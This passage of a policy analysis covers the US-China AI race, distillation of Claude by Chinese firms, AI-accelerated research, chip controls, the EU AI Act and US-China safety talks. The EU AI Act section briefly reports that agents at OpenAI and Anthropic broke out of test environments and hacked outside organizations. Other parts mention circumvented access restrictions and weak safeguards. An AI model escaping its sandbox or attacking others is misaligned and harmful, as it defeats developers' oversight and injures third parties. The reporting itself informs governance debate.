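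Much of the dispute is therefore about how much a country gains by racing alone. Trump's claim that "whoever wins AI wins" implies that the gain is large, but Arbel and Tokson think it is small because the race has no finish line. The space race ended when someone reached the Moon, but countries will keep improving AI indefinitely, and rivals have usually copied new weapons before long. A lasting victory would require conquering the other country or destroying its ability to do AI research, which few people who talk about winning the race say they want.

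Arbel and Tokson are also skeptical of the commercial benefit of leading in AI, since customers can easily switch to another model. Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and published it in 2017. OpenAI then used it to overtake Google. Arbel and Tokson add that talk of a race can start one, because each country sees the other's investment as a threat and invests more in response.

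They concede that the United States has kept its lead in stealth aircraft for decades, and that leads in the machines that print advanced chips have also lasted. Both technologies depend on factories and practical know-how that are hard to copy. This matters more than they allow, because frontier AI runs on chips made with those machines. China may find it easy to imitate American models but hard to match the computing power behind them.

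The two-by-two example applies to pauses and other rules that slow development a lot. A law that delays developers by a few days hardly changes any of the payoffs, so the United States can pass one without knowing which game it is playing.

### Whether American progress pulls China along

The 0 in the table is based on the assumption that China can race without the United States. *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026) instead compares the United States to a speedboat and China to a water skier behind it, so China slows down when the United States does. In that case, China would gain much less from an American slowdown, and the United States might do better by holding back even if China didn't.

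The best evidence for this is distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) traces 16 million exchanges with Claude to fraudulent accounts. It attributes more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The three companies mostly wanted Claude's skills in reasoning, coding and using software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude write out step-by-step reasoning and produce censorship-safe answers to politically sensitive questions.

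When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This fits the water skier comparison, because the American release immediately gave a Chinese developer something better to copy. OpenAI has made similar accusations. According to Just Security, it told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' outputs.

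Anthropic wants tighter chip controls, so it has a reason to emphasize copying rather than Chinese skill. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much the Chinese models improved because of them. DeepSeek, the best known of the three companies, accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. A better test would be whether Chinese models improve soon after each American release and stall when American companies shut down the accounts.

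Ideas also spread without cheating. Researchers had long suspected that models would do better if they spent more computing power on each answer, and the release of OpenAI's o1 confirmed it four months before DeepSeek's R1. China also has spies, and Lohn (2026) testified to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission that hacking is one of several tools the Chinese Communist Party uses to acquire American technology.

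Chinese developers can do much more than copy American models. In *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (2026), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, Matt Sheehan points out that China produces more top AI researchers than any other country and that companies like Alibaba can build at enormous scale. After DeepSeek released R1, Meta reportedly set up teams to work out how it had been made so efficiently, which Meta is unlikely to have done if R1 were just a copy. If American developers stopped for a year, Chinese developers would probably slow down for a while and then make progress on their own.

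China may also care less about having the best model. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says limited resources and government policy have led Chinese developers to compete in other ways. Astral Codex Ten describes a plan to stay a year or two behind the American frontier while putting AI into factories, robots and drones faster than the United States does. If that is the plan, a rule that slows the use of AI in American businesses would help China more than a rule that slows the release of frontier models.

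### AI that speeds up AI research

A lead of a few months could become permanent if AI speeds up AI research. The leading country would use its models to build better ones, and its rivals would fall further behind each month. That would make the case for rushing much stronger.

AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks there in 2026, interviewing employees and studying internal data. They concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Their benchmark estimate was 1.9 times the old rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The estimate fell to 1.4 when they included models from all developers.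 They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of Anthropic's speed-up.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed information that could help other developers move faster, which suggests it thinks rivals would learn quickly from what it knows.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers must be working. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. For overall progress to double without extra computing power, algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If research depends equally on people's work and on computing power for experiments, the work has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Because new ideas also get harder to find, Cotra puts the current speedup at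 roughly ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

If American AI progress speeds up, the effect on the country's lead over China depends on whether Chinese developers speed up too. Suppose China is seven months behind and American progress doubles while Chinese progress stays the same. After a year, the United States will have made two years' worth of progress at the old pace and China one, so China will be 19 months behind. But if both countries double their pace, the American lead would shrink, because China could cover the original gap in three and a half months.

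Chinese developers have less computing power for AI researchers to use, so their progress will probably speed up less. They also can't distill models that American companies don't release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says the acceleration is hard to see in Anthropic's public models but clear once its internal ones are included. If American companies keep their most useful research models internal, Chinese developers are no longer like a water skier pulled along by American progress.

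Arbel and Tokson reply that a lasting lead would require self-improving AI to keep making exponential gains, whereas most technologies run into diminishing returns. They expect hardware and electricity to become the limits, and China is good at building power plants. In 2024 it added generating capacity equal to roughly a third of the US grid, not more than the whole grid, as they write. They made this argument in May. Mowshowitz reports that METR has since found no clear bottleneck to further acceleration, although Anthropic redacted that analysis too. Their argument may still prove right, but METR's finding makes it less reassuring.

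The faster research moves, the more progress is lost to limits on internal research. At double the old pace, a 30-day pause loses what used to be 60 days of progress. Faster research also strengthens the case for checking internal models, since a company whose research moves ten times as fast has less time to notice that something has gone wrong.

### China's own rules

China already has far more binding AI regulation than the United States. Sheehan counts more than half a dozen national regulations, beginning with rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021. The most important came in 2023 and covers generative AI offered to the public. Developers must screen their training data, register their models and test them before release, partly by asking them thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, from "incitement to subvert state power" to age discrimination. A model must give "correct"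 answers to at least 90% of the questions.

By the end of 2025, developers had filed more than 700 generative models with the Cyberspace Administration of China, according to figures from the state broadcaster CGTN that Graylin and Rosenwasser cite. Companies must also label AI-generated content, and the regulator can fine, suspend or blacklist those that break the rules.

The rules slowed companies down at first. Some waited several months for approval, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses. Chinese models still largely caught up with American ones. Sheehan doesn't think the rules caused this, and gives more credit to China's researchers and large technology companies. But he says it helped that Beijing wrote narrow rules quickly and left many details to technical standards. Regulators who barely understood algorithms in 2022 also learned from years of meetings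 with developers, which made enforcement faster and more reasonable. Loesel is probably right that a light registry turned into a licensing system, but the licenses seem to have become easier to get.

This is good evidence that a country can review models before release and still have a fast-moving AI industry. But China might have caught up sooner without the review, and lost months are easier to make up when someone else has already shown what works. The 700 filings show how many models developers registered, but data on how long they waited would be much more useful to Congress.

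China's rules are also mostly meant to prevent models from embarrassing the Communist Party, not from helping to build a weapon or escaping their developer's control. DeepSeek must follow these rules because it offers its models to the Chinese public, but CAISI still found DeepSeek's safeguards easy to get around. China's record is therefore weak evidence of how quickly developers could meet a serious frontier safety standard. It is also no guide to limits on internal research, because the generative AI rules apply to models that the public uses.

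Beijing introduced its AI rules while Washington had no comparable law and kept them after the Trump administration turned against regulation, so they are not evidence that China follows an American example. Singer and Sheehan (2025) find in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that Chinese policy has shifted between control and growth as the leadership's view of the country's technological and economic position has changed. If so, Beijing might relax its rules when it thinks China is behind, regardless of what Congress does about safety.

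Chinese officials worry about more than censorship. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) found that AI safety had become a higher priority for Beijing but remained tied up with geopolitical competition. Newer Chinese rules deal with psychological harm and job losses. These rules do constrain companies, but they wouldn't reassure an American who wants to know whether Moonshot tests its models' ability to help with biological weapons.

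### Chip exports and the American lead

American chip policy probably matters much more to the country's lead over China in AI than safety rules do. In 2025, Astral Codex Ten cited projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how much computing power the two countries would add in 2026. The American increase ranged from 31 times China's, if nobody smuggled chips into China, to about twice China's, if Washington allowed sales of advanced chips to China.

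These ratios can be turned into months with the same method as the earlier cost calculation. If a tenfold advantage gives a seven-month lead, the results are:

| Policy | American advantage in added compute | Implied lead |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls with no smuggling | 31-fold | 10.4 months |
| Export controls with smuggling at its usual rate | 10-fold | 7 months |
| The same, plus safety rules that add 2% to training costs | 9.8-fold | 6.9 months |
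| Sales of advanced chips to China | 2-fold | 2.1 months |

Allowing chip sales would shorten the United States' lead by almost five months, while the safety rules would shorten it by less than two days. Even a law that stopped all work for 30 days would shorten it by only about a fifth as much as the chip sales would. These figures are rough because the ratios cover only one year's new chips, and both countries have many older ones. Washington has since allowed limited sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, so none of the rows describes current policy exactly.

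Beijing responded to the H200 decision by discouraging Chinese developers from buying the chip, even though it was better than the domestic ones they could get, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. They conclude that China isn't racing toward human-level AI. That may be true, but Beijing could also be competing by accepting weaker models now so that it won't depend on American chips later.

Graylin and Rosenwasser think American export controls on chips have backfired, because China narrowed the gap with the United States while they were in force and Chinese companies learned to build cheaper models. But the gap might have narrowed faster without the controls. Alexander notes that the main Chinese developers trained largely on American chips that they had stockpiled before the controls or smuggled in afterward, so the controls had not yet had their full effect. The agency that polices smuggling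 had about $50 million a year for its work on chips, only twice what he estimates one company would spend on safety testing.

He also says some opponents of safety rules are inconsistent. Sacks warns that regulation would let China catch up, but he has questioned whether selling AI chips abroad hurts the United States. Beijing's reaction to the H200 casts doubt on the usual defense of such sales, which is that China will stay dependent on American chips if it can buy them.

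### Beijing's reaction to calls for a slowdown

American AI executives publicly supported slowing down twice in 2026, and the Chinese government reacted very differently each time. In June and July, Sam Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies said that safety might require a slowdown. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Zhuang and Sheehan, 2026) reports that Chinese media covered the statements but the government did not officially respond.

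In his September essay, Amodei also asked Washington to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to foreign data centers (Stan 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Within days, China's foreign ministry called the essay "fearmongering", and the Global Times, a nationalist state newspaper, called it a "Cold War script". The newspaper also quoted experts who said that both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China (Qi 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*).

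Zhuang finds that the official attacks were overwhelmingly about how Amodei treated China, not about the idea of slowing down. Outside the government, many Chinese technology and policy experts doubted Amodei's motives or thought the plan wouldn't work, but they did not go as far as rejecting it. A few influential experts privately said they were interested in slowing down in response to frontier risks.

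The chip proposals probably explain much of the difference, though perhaps not all of it, because the essay was also more detailed and more prominent than the summer statements. This is a problem for Amodei's plan, because chip controls give the United States a longer lead and therefore more time to be careful, but also make Beijing more likely to see American caution as a trick. A law requiring American developers to test their models would give Beijing much less to object to, but it wouldn't give Chinese developers any reason to test theirs.

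## Coordinating safety rules with allies

If America's allies shared its testing rules, Chinese developers would have a reason to follow them too, because they want customers in Japan and Germany. Shared rules would also be harder to escape, because a company that moved its data centers to another country would still have to pass the same tests to sell in most rich markets.

The main attraction of shared safety rules for American companies is a larger market for safe AI. Suppose that making a model more reliable costs $30 million and American buyers would pay an extra $20 million for it. The developer would lose $10 million by doing the work. If four allied markets of the same size accepted the same evidence of reliability, buyers would pay an extra $100 million, and the developer would gain $70 million. This assumes that buyers will pay for safety, which is true of some and probably not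 of most.

### One audit accepted in five markets

Under a mutual recognition agreement, one country accepts another's tests or certificates as meeting its own rules. Suppose a developer sells in five markets and each requires a $5 million audit, for a total of $25 million. With mutual recognition, the developer pays for one audit and perhaps $500,000 of paperwork in each of the other four markets, or $7 million in all.

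OpenAI would hardly notice the $18 million it saved, but a smaller developer might notice its own savings. If that developer expected to make $3 million from selling in South Korea, a separate Korean audit would turn the profit into a $2 million loss, and the company would stay out. With mutual recognition, it would make $2.5 million.

Delay costs developers more than the fees do. In the earlier example, a 30-day delay cost a large developer $200 million in sales. If half of those sales were abroad and foreign auditors started only after the American auditor had finished, the second delay would cost another $100 million.

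Mutual recognition doesn't automatically help American companies against Chinese ones, because Moonshot could hire the same auditor and save the same $18 million. American companies gain an advantage only if their models do better on the tests, as they did when CAISI compared them with DeepSeek's. Open-weight models are a further problem, since people can download them whether or not anyone has audited them.

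Agreements also differ in how much each side accepts from the other. In the easier kind, an American laboratory tests a product against European rules and Europe accepts the result. In the harder kind, Europe accepts that a product meeting American rules is safe enough. The United States and the EU signed an agreement of the easier kind in 1998. It worked for telecommunications equipment but never came into use for medical devices. The two sides also agreed to rely on each other's inspections of drug factories, but American regulators didn't accept the inspectors of every EU country until 2019, and a 21-year delay would be too long for AI companies.

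Coordination is difficult partly because each country has to trust the others' inspectors. A developer that can choose among five countries' auditors has an incentive to choose the most lenient, and foreign regulators learned from the 737 MAX crashes that another country's checks can fail.

There are also very few required audits for allies to recognize so far. No federal law requires an audit of a frontier model, and Illinois is the only state that requires one. CSIS notes that the text of the EU's AI Act doesn't require outside evaluation either, though the code of practice calls for it in many cases. OpenAI wants Congress to require yearly audits based on common standards, so that one audit could count in several jurisdictions. This would help OpenAI, which sells almost everywhere, and smaller exporters would benefit even more.

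### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a more ambitious plan, in which an International AI Organization would certify countries rather than companies. Governments would first agree on minimum standards. The organization would then check whether each country had put them into law and could enforce them.

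Certified countries would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified ones. They could also refuse to sell advanced chips to uncertified countries. A country would have to write these restrictions into its own law to be certified, so enforcement would happen by default. Governments would need political will to avoid punishing a violator, whereas under most treaties they need it to impose the punishment.

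The plan borrows from aviation. A UN agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization, sets safety standards and audits how well governments apply them. The FAA separately assesses whether other countries meet the standards, and it can ban the airlines of those that don't. China accepts foreign pilots' licenses only if they meet the same standards, so rivals can share a system like this.

Certifying countries also helps to protect trade secrets. Foreign inspectors at OpenAI might learn how it trains its models, and Trager and colleagues mention the belief that some countries have used the International Atomic Energy Agency to pick up nuclear secrets. Under their plan, American officials would inspect American companies and Chinese officials would inspect Chinese ones. But each country would have to trust the other's officials to do their job. The organization would also need to know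 a lot about frontier models to write useful standards, so some secrets could still leak.

The import ban is the weakest part of the plan. An airport can turn away a plane, but a customs officer can't tell whether a car's engineers used Qwen. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods. A ban would also do little direct damage to Chinese developers who give their models away, but it would hurt the companies that build on those models, including American ones such as Airbnb.

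The plan's example of a licensing threshold is also outdated. It would require a license for any model trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in today's state laws. Trager and colleagues expected the number to change over time, but changing it would require many governments to agree.

One proposal is to start with a small group of countries and expand later. A group that included the United States, the EU, Britain and Japan would have a market big enough that other countries would want access to it. But if one key market left, the rest might stop enforcing the rules too.

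### How European rules spread

A large market can spread its rules to other countries without an international agreement. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls this the "Brussels effect", after the EU's headquarters. When a company has to change a product to sell it in Europe, it often sells the changed version everywhere because making two versions costs more. Other governments may then copy the European law, since their companies already follow it.

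Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, examined whether an early draft of the EU's AI Act would lead companies to adopt European rules worldwide. They thought this was more likely if the European market was too big to abandon, the rules were stricter than elsewhere, regulators could enforce them well, customers wouldn't leave over a somewhat costlier or worse product, and a separate version was expensive to make. They expected it for some high-risk products, such as medical devices, but thought it less likely for products that already differ by country, such as credit scoring systems.

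The last condition matters most for frontier models. Suppose following a European rule everywhere costs a developer $20 million more than following it only in Europe. The developer will sell one version everywhere if making a separate European version costs $50 million, but will sell two if it costs $5 million.

By this reasoning, European rules on testing and security should spread easily. The results of testing whether a model can help build a weapon apply in every market, and a developer can't protect the model's weights from theft in one country alone. Rules about what a chatbot may say or which features it may offer should spread less, because a company can change or remove these in individual countries. *Why U.S. Leadership in AI Necessitates Global Collaboration* (Knight, 2025) reports that Meta and Apple had already held models back from the EU. Knight, a former adviser at the US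 AI Safety Institute, saw this as a loss for both Western AI companies and Europe.

Siegmann and Anderljung doubted that a "Washington effect" would occur, because they didn't expect the United States to pass stricter rules than the EU. They were right about Congress, but they also thought California's rules might influence federal law, and the FRONTIER Act does borrow heavily from state laws.

### The EU AI Act and its first test

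The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Every developer that offers such a model in the EU must write technical documentation, give other companies the information they need to build on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Free open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose a "systemic risk".

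The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, and the European Commission can also designate smaller models as posing one. Developers of these models must also test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. They can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary code of practice or in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

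The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in sales, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion, 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation.

Anthropic and OpenAI may be the first to face these powers. In the summer of 2026, agents at both companies broke out of test environments and hacked other organizations, Hugging Face in OpenAI's case and three organizations in Anthropic's. The Commission asked both companies for information in October. Formal investigations could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission says only that it is assessing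 the companies' replies.

It isn't clear that the Act covers the two breaches, because it exempts research and both took place during testing. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported in October that lawyers disputed the law's reach. Bloomberg's sources, however, said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. If the exemption is broad, the strictest frontier law in force barely covers models that companies use only internally, and several of the most serious incidents so far have happened during internal work.

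The investigations could also discourage openness, since both companies disclosed the breaches themselves. Nguyen's proposed reporting system would avoid this problem by staying separate from any agency that punishes companies. But a regulator that ignored AI agents hacking outside organizations would be failing at its job.

### Whether American silence leaves the rules to Europe

Some American officials worry that other governments will write the rules if Congress doesn't. Michael Daniel, the former White House cybersecurity coordinator, told CyberScoop that the United States could find itself "forced to play the follower". Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, hopes that allies will work within the rules if Americans create them.

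The EU has the strongest published rules for frontier models, and American companies follow them because they want European customers. These companies would still have to follow EU rules if Congress passed its own law, just as carmakers have to meet both European and American standards. An American law would help mainly by giving federal negotiators something to trade. They could offer to accept European tests if Europe accepted American ones, which they can't do while the United States has no required tests.

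Although Congress has been silent, American companies and researchers helped write the EU's code of practice. Knight urged the US government to take part in the drafting too, rather than complain about the result. European officials are also open to easing their rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, partly because European companies had complained about the burden.

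The Brussels effect could still hurt American companies if Europe writes a bad rule and those companies end up following it everywhere. That is a good reason for Washington to help write European rules, whatever it decides to do at home.

### The institute network, the G7 and the summits

Governments have made the most practical progress on testing methods. On November 21, 2024, government bodies from nine countries and the European Commission met in San Francisco to launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. At a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator, according to the British government press release *Efforts to share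 best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

The network has published three joint tests. American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first, a pilot, in November 2024. The second, in February 2025, covered cybersecurity and how well models' safeguards work in different languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), the report on the language tests, covers languages including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The third joint test, in July 2025, tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking ability. The European Commission says its AI Office was one of three members that ran the hacking tests.

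The United States did not take part in the third exercise, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found no later exercise. In the third, the institutes mainly wanted to learn how to test agents, and none of the exercises was meant to decide which models are safe.

Mutual recognition is impossible without shared testing methods, because two honest auditors could otherwise reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of completing a dangerous hacking task on each attempt. A laboratory that lets it try once will probably report that it failed, while one that lets it try ten times has a 65% chance of seeing it succeed at least once.

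The network's first best-practice guide, finished in July 2026, deals with this kind of problem. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it covers how outside evaluators should choose tests, draw out a model's full abilities, keep records and make results comparable. The guide builds on guidance from NIST, the American standards agency, which makes it a good example of American influence that doesn't depend on a law. But the network can't require anyone to use the guide, and none of its members has promised to accept another's results.

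The G7, a group of seven large democracies, has tried to get companies to describe their safety work in a common form. In October 2023 it agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, through talks known as the Hiroshima process. In 2025 the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, began publishing companies' reports on how they follow the code. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft took part in the first round. Having one report that many governments can read saves some effort, but nobody checks whether the report is true, so it can't replace an audit.

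The AI summits have moved away from safety. Britain hosted the first in 2023 as the AI Safety Summit, and the United States and China both signed its declaration. France called its 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, and India called the next one the AI Impact Summit. CSIS describes a broader shift in such meetings toward investment, adoption and national control of AI. Knight reports that Washington barred key AI policy staff from attending the Paris summit, including one who had planned a panel there. The American delegation then refused to sign the joint statement. Britain also refused, so the disagreement wasn't simply between the Trump administration and everyone else.

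### Exporting American AI

The Trump administration's plan for winning foreign markets relies on sales support rather than shared rules. In July 2025 the president ordered the Commerce Department to set up a program for exporting American AI. Groups of companies propose complete packages, from chips to applications, and the government can then support them with diplomacy, loans and loan guarantees.

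The program responds to how China sold telecommunications equipment. Knight notes that Huawei's equipment ended up in over 70% of 4G networks across sub-Saharan Africa, and that Chinese subsidies could spread Chinese AI in the same way. Cheap credit would probably counter those subsidies better than a safety certificate, because a government that can't afford the American package won't buy it, however well it has been tested.

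But the two approaches could work together. The packages already have to include security measures, so the Commerce Department could also require test results in a form that allied institutes accept. A Kenyan ministry could then ask Kenya's own institute, a network member, to assess the results. This would cost little compared with the chips. It wouldn't reassure buyers who fear that Washington might switch the model off, and that fear has been a bigger problem for the program since June 2026.

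### The case against shared rules

President Trump rejected international oversight of AI in a speech to the UN General Assembly on September 22, 2026, calling it a "globalist scheme" to control the technology. Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, reports that he also refused to "stifle growth" of something he expects to be bigger than the industrial revolution. The administration had taken the same position a year earlier, when White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralized control and global governance of AI.

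Most allies don't have a leading frontier developer. If a shared rule delays every new model by a month, most of the lost sales are American, while the allies get much of the safety benefit. They therefore have reason to ask for more caution than Americans would choose. Their own businesses would also have to wait for better models, which limits how much caution they would ask for but doesn't make their interests the same as America's.

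Shared rules are also harder to correct. Congress could drop a useless test in a single bill, but if the United States had agreed on that test with four other governments, American companies could lose access to those four markets if it dropped the test alone. AI changes so quickly that this could be a real problem within a year or two.

Opponents add that foreign rules tend to fall on American companies. The EU's compute threshold, like those of the American states, mostly covers American models, and the first two companies that the Commission may investigate are both American. But this is weak evidence of bias, because both companies had said that their own agents hacked other organizations. The evidence would be much stronger if the Commission had picked them for their size.

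Trump's objection applies much more to some forms of cooperation than to others. Under the plan by Trager and colleagues, an international body could decide that American law was inadequate, and other countries would then restrict American products. People who care about sovereignty have good reason to dislike that. Mutual recognition gives no one that power. Each country keeps its own law and can withdraw. Countries can keep some freedom to act alone even within a stricter system. In 2015, for example, after a Russian airliner crashed near the Egyptian resort of Sharm el-Sheikh, Britain stopped flights there without waiting for the UN's aviation agency.

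The companies that would have to follow the rules are less worried about sovereignty. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were due to brief the Security Council on AI and international security the day after Trump's speech. Before the General Assembly met, leaders of more than 20 countries, most of them European, had called for binding safety measures. Neither the United States nor China supported the call, so it came mainly from governments with few frontier models to regulate.

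### What stands in the way

The American state laws deal only with catastrophes, while EU law also covers harms such as manipulation and threats to people's rights. An American audit therefore couldn't fully satisfy European law, but it could cover the shared part, such as tests of whether a model can help with weapons or hacking, and European auditors could check the rest. If the shared part were 80% of a $5 million European audit, the developer would save $4 million.

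Some allies also want AI of their own. France has Mistral, which competes with OpenAI for European customers, so a French official may not see cheaper market access for OpenAI as a benefit. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, Reddy's article in an Indian policy newsletter, argues that American control over who can use frontier models has strengthened the case for what many governments call AI sovereignty. These allies could still cooperate on safety, since countries that build their own models need to test them too, but they might use shared rules to help their own companies catch up.

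Trade disputes make it harder to coordinate safety rules with allies. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered unfair to American technology companies. That December, the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the EU's digital rules, from entering the United States. If the European Commission fined OpenAI $1 billion, the administration would very likely treat it as an attack on American business, and talks between the United States and the EU about accepting each other's audits might end.

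The hardest obstacle may be allies' doubt that the United States would keep an agreement. The United States skipped the network's third joint test, and in June 2026 allied countries' citizens lost access to two American models without warning. The White House also won't publish the rules for an American safety review, so allied governments can't recognize it.

Congress could fix some of this by publishing the tests' standards and deadlines and by limiting the use of export controls against customers in countries that accept American audits. The FRONTIER Act's limit on other federal powers partly does the second. But a later Congress could repeal the law, so an ally might reasonably keep a Chinese or homegrown open-weight model on its own servers as a backup.

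## Communicating with China about AI safety

Even if every American ally adopted the same tests, the tests wouldn't cover a model that a Chinese company used only internally or sold only in China. To influence how such models are built, the United States has to deal with the Chinese government. The two governments could talk about the risks, warn each other of serious incidents, share methods for making AI safe, or agree on limits to what their developers may do. Talking takes the least trust and agreeing on limits takes the most. By late 2026 the two countries were talking and had promised to set up a way to send warnings.

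### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, according to Fudan University, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. In the Brookings commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) blame the talks' poor result on mismatched delegations. The United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted into politics and trade. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that the delegations differed because Beijing saw the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as earlier climate talks had done, while Washington wanted a specialized channel for managing AI risks.

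In November 2024, Biden and Xi each said that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither leader's commitment depended on the other's. Each government wanted the policy anyway, and they negotiated only when and how to announce it. The statement is therefore a weak precedent for an agreement in which either side gives up something it wants.

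The official talks lapsed after Trump returned to office. In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to restart them, as China's foreign ministry confirmed on gov.cn, the Chinese government's website. On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents that threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted.

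Within a week, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments announced a dialogue and an incident channel. The American text is a fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese text appeared as Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). They differ mainly in what they call the technology:

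| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |

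The American text uses the term "super intelligence", which, read literally, might not cover any model on sale today, though Trump uses it for AI in general. According to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), the White House says both leaders agreed to adopt the term, but the Chinese text doesn't use it. This difference hardly matters while the two sides are only exchanging views, but it could matter if they had to decide quickly whether an incident was covered.

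The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Asia-Pacific countries. There, Trump opposed global regulation of AI and Xi called for cooperation on safety, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

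The public account of this agreement comes from Bessent. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. As Bessent describes it, the agreement is much broader than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But "involved" is a weaker word than "control", since an officer who approves a list of targets without time to check any of them is still involved in the decision.

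### What the United States gets from talking

Former officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) say that talks with China give the United States insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. China also learns about the United States from them. If American officials keep asking about attacks on power grids, for example, their Chinese counterparts can guess where the Americans feel exposed.

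In *Before the first AI crisis*, written for the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that the United States and China need "a habit of talking" before something goes wrong. If officials met every few months, they would at least know whom to call. Kyle Chan says Chinese experts see official talks as a sign that they have permission to take part, according to *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), the state newspaper China Daily's report on a Brookings event.

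In the stag hunt described earlier, each country holds back only if it expects the other to. A friendly meeting is weak evidence of what a rival's developers will do, so talks alone probably won't change either country's choice.

The United States can talk with China about AI safety without passing a new law. Still, domestic rules give American officials something to explain, and MacCarthy and Schonander think the June executive order on frontier models helps in this way. But the administration has since refused to publish the framework it wrote under that order. It would be odd for its officials to discuss with Beijing a review process that they won't describe to most American startups.

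American and Chinese experts outside government have kept talking throughout. Diplomats call these meetings Track Two when everyone attends in a private capacity and Track 1.5 when some officials join. *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026) describes a network of such dialogues at think tanks and universities. *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (MLex, 2026) reports that a Track 1.5 meeting in Beijing in August 2026 had AI on its agenda.

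The best-known series of meetings for scientists is the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In Beijing in March 2024, its participants proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, including copying itself without human approval and helping to build weapons of mass destruction. The scientists could not enforce them, but they showed that Chinese and American experts can agree on a specific list.

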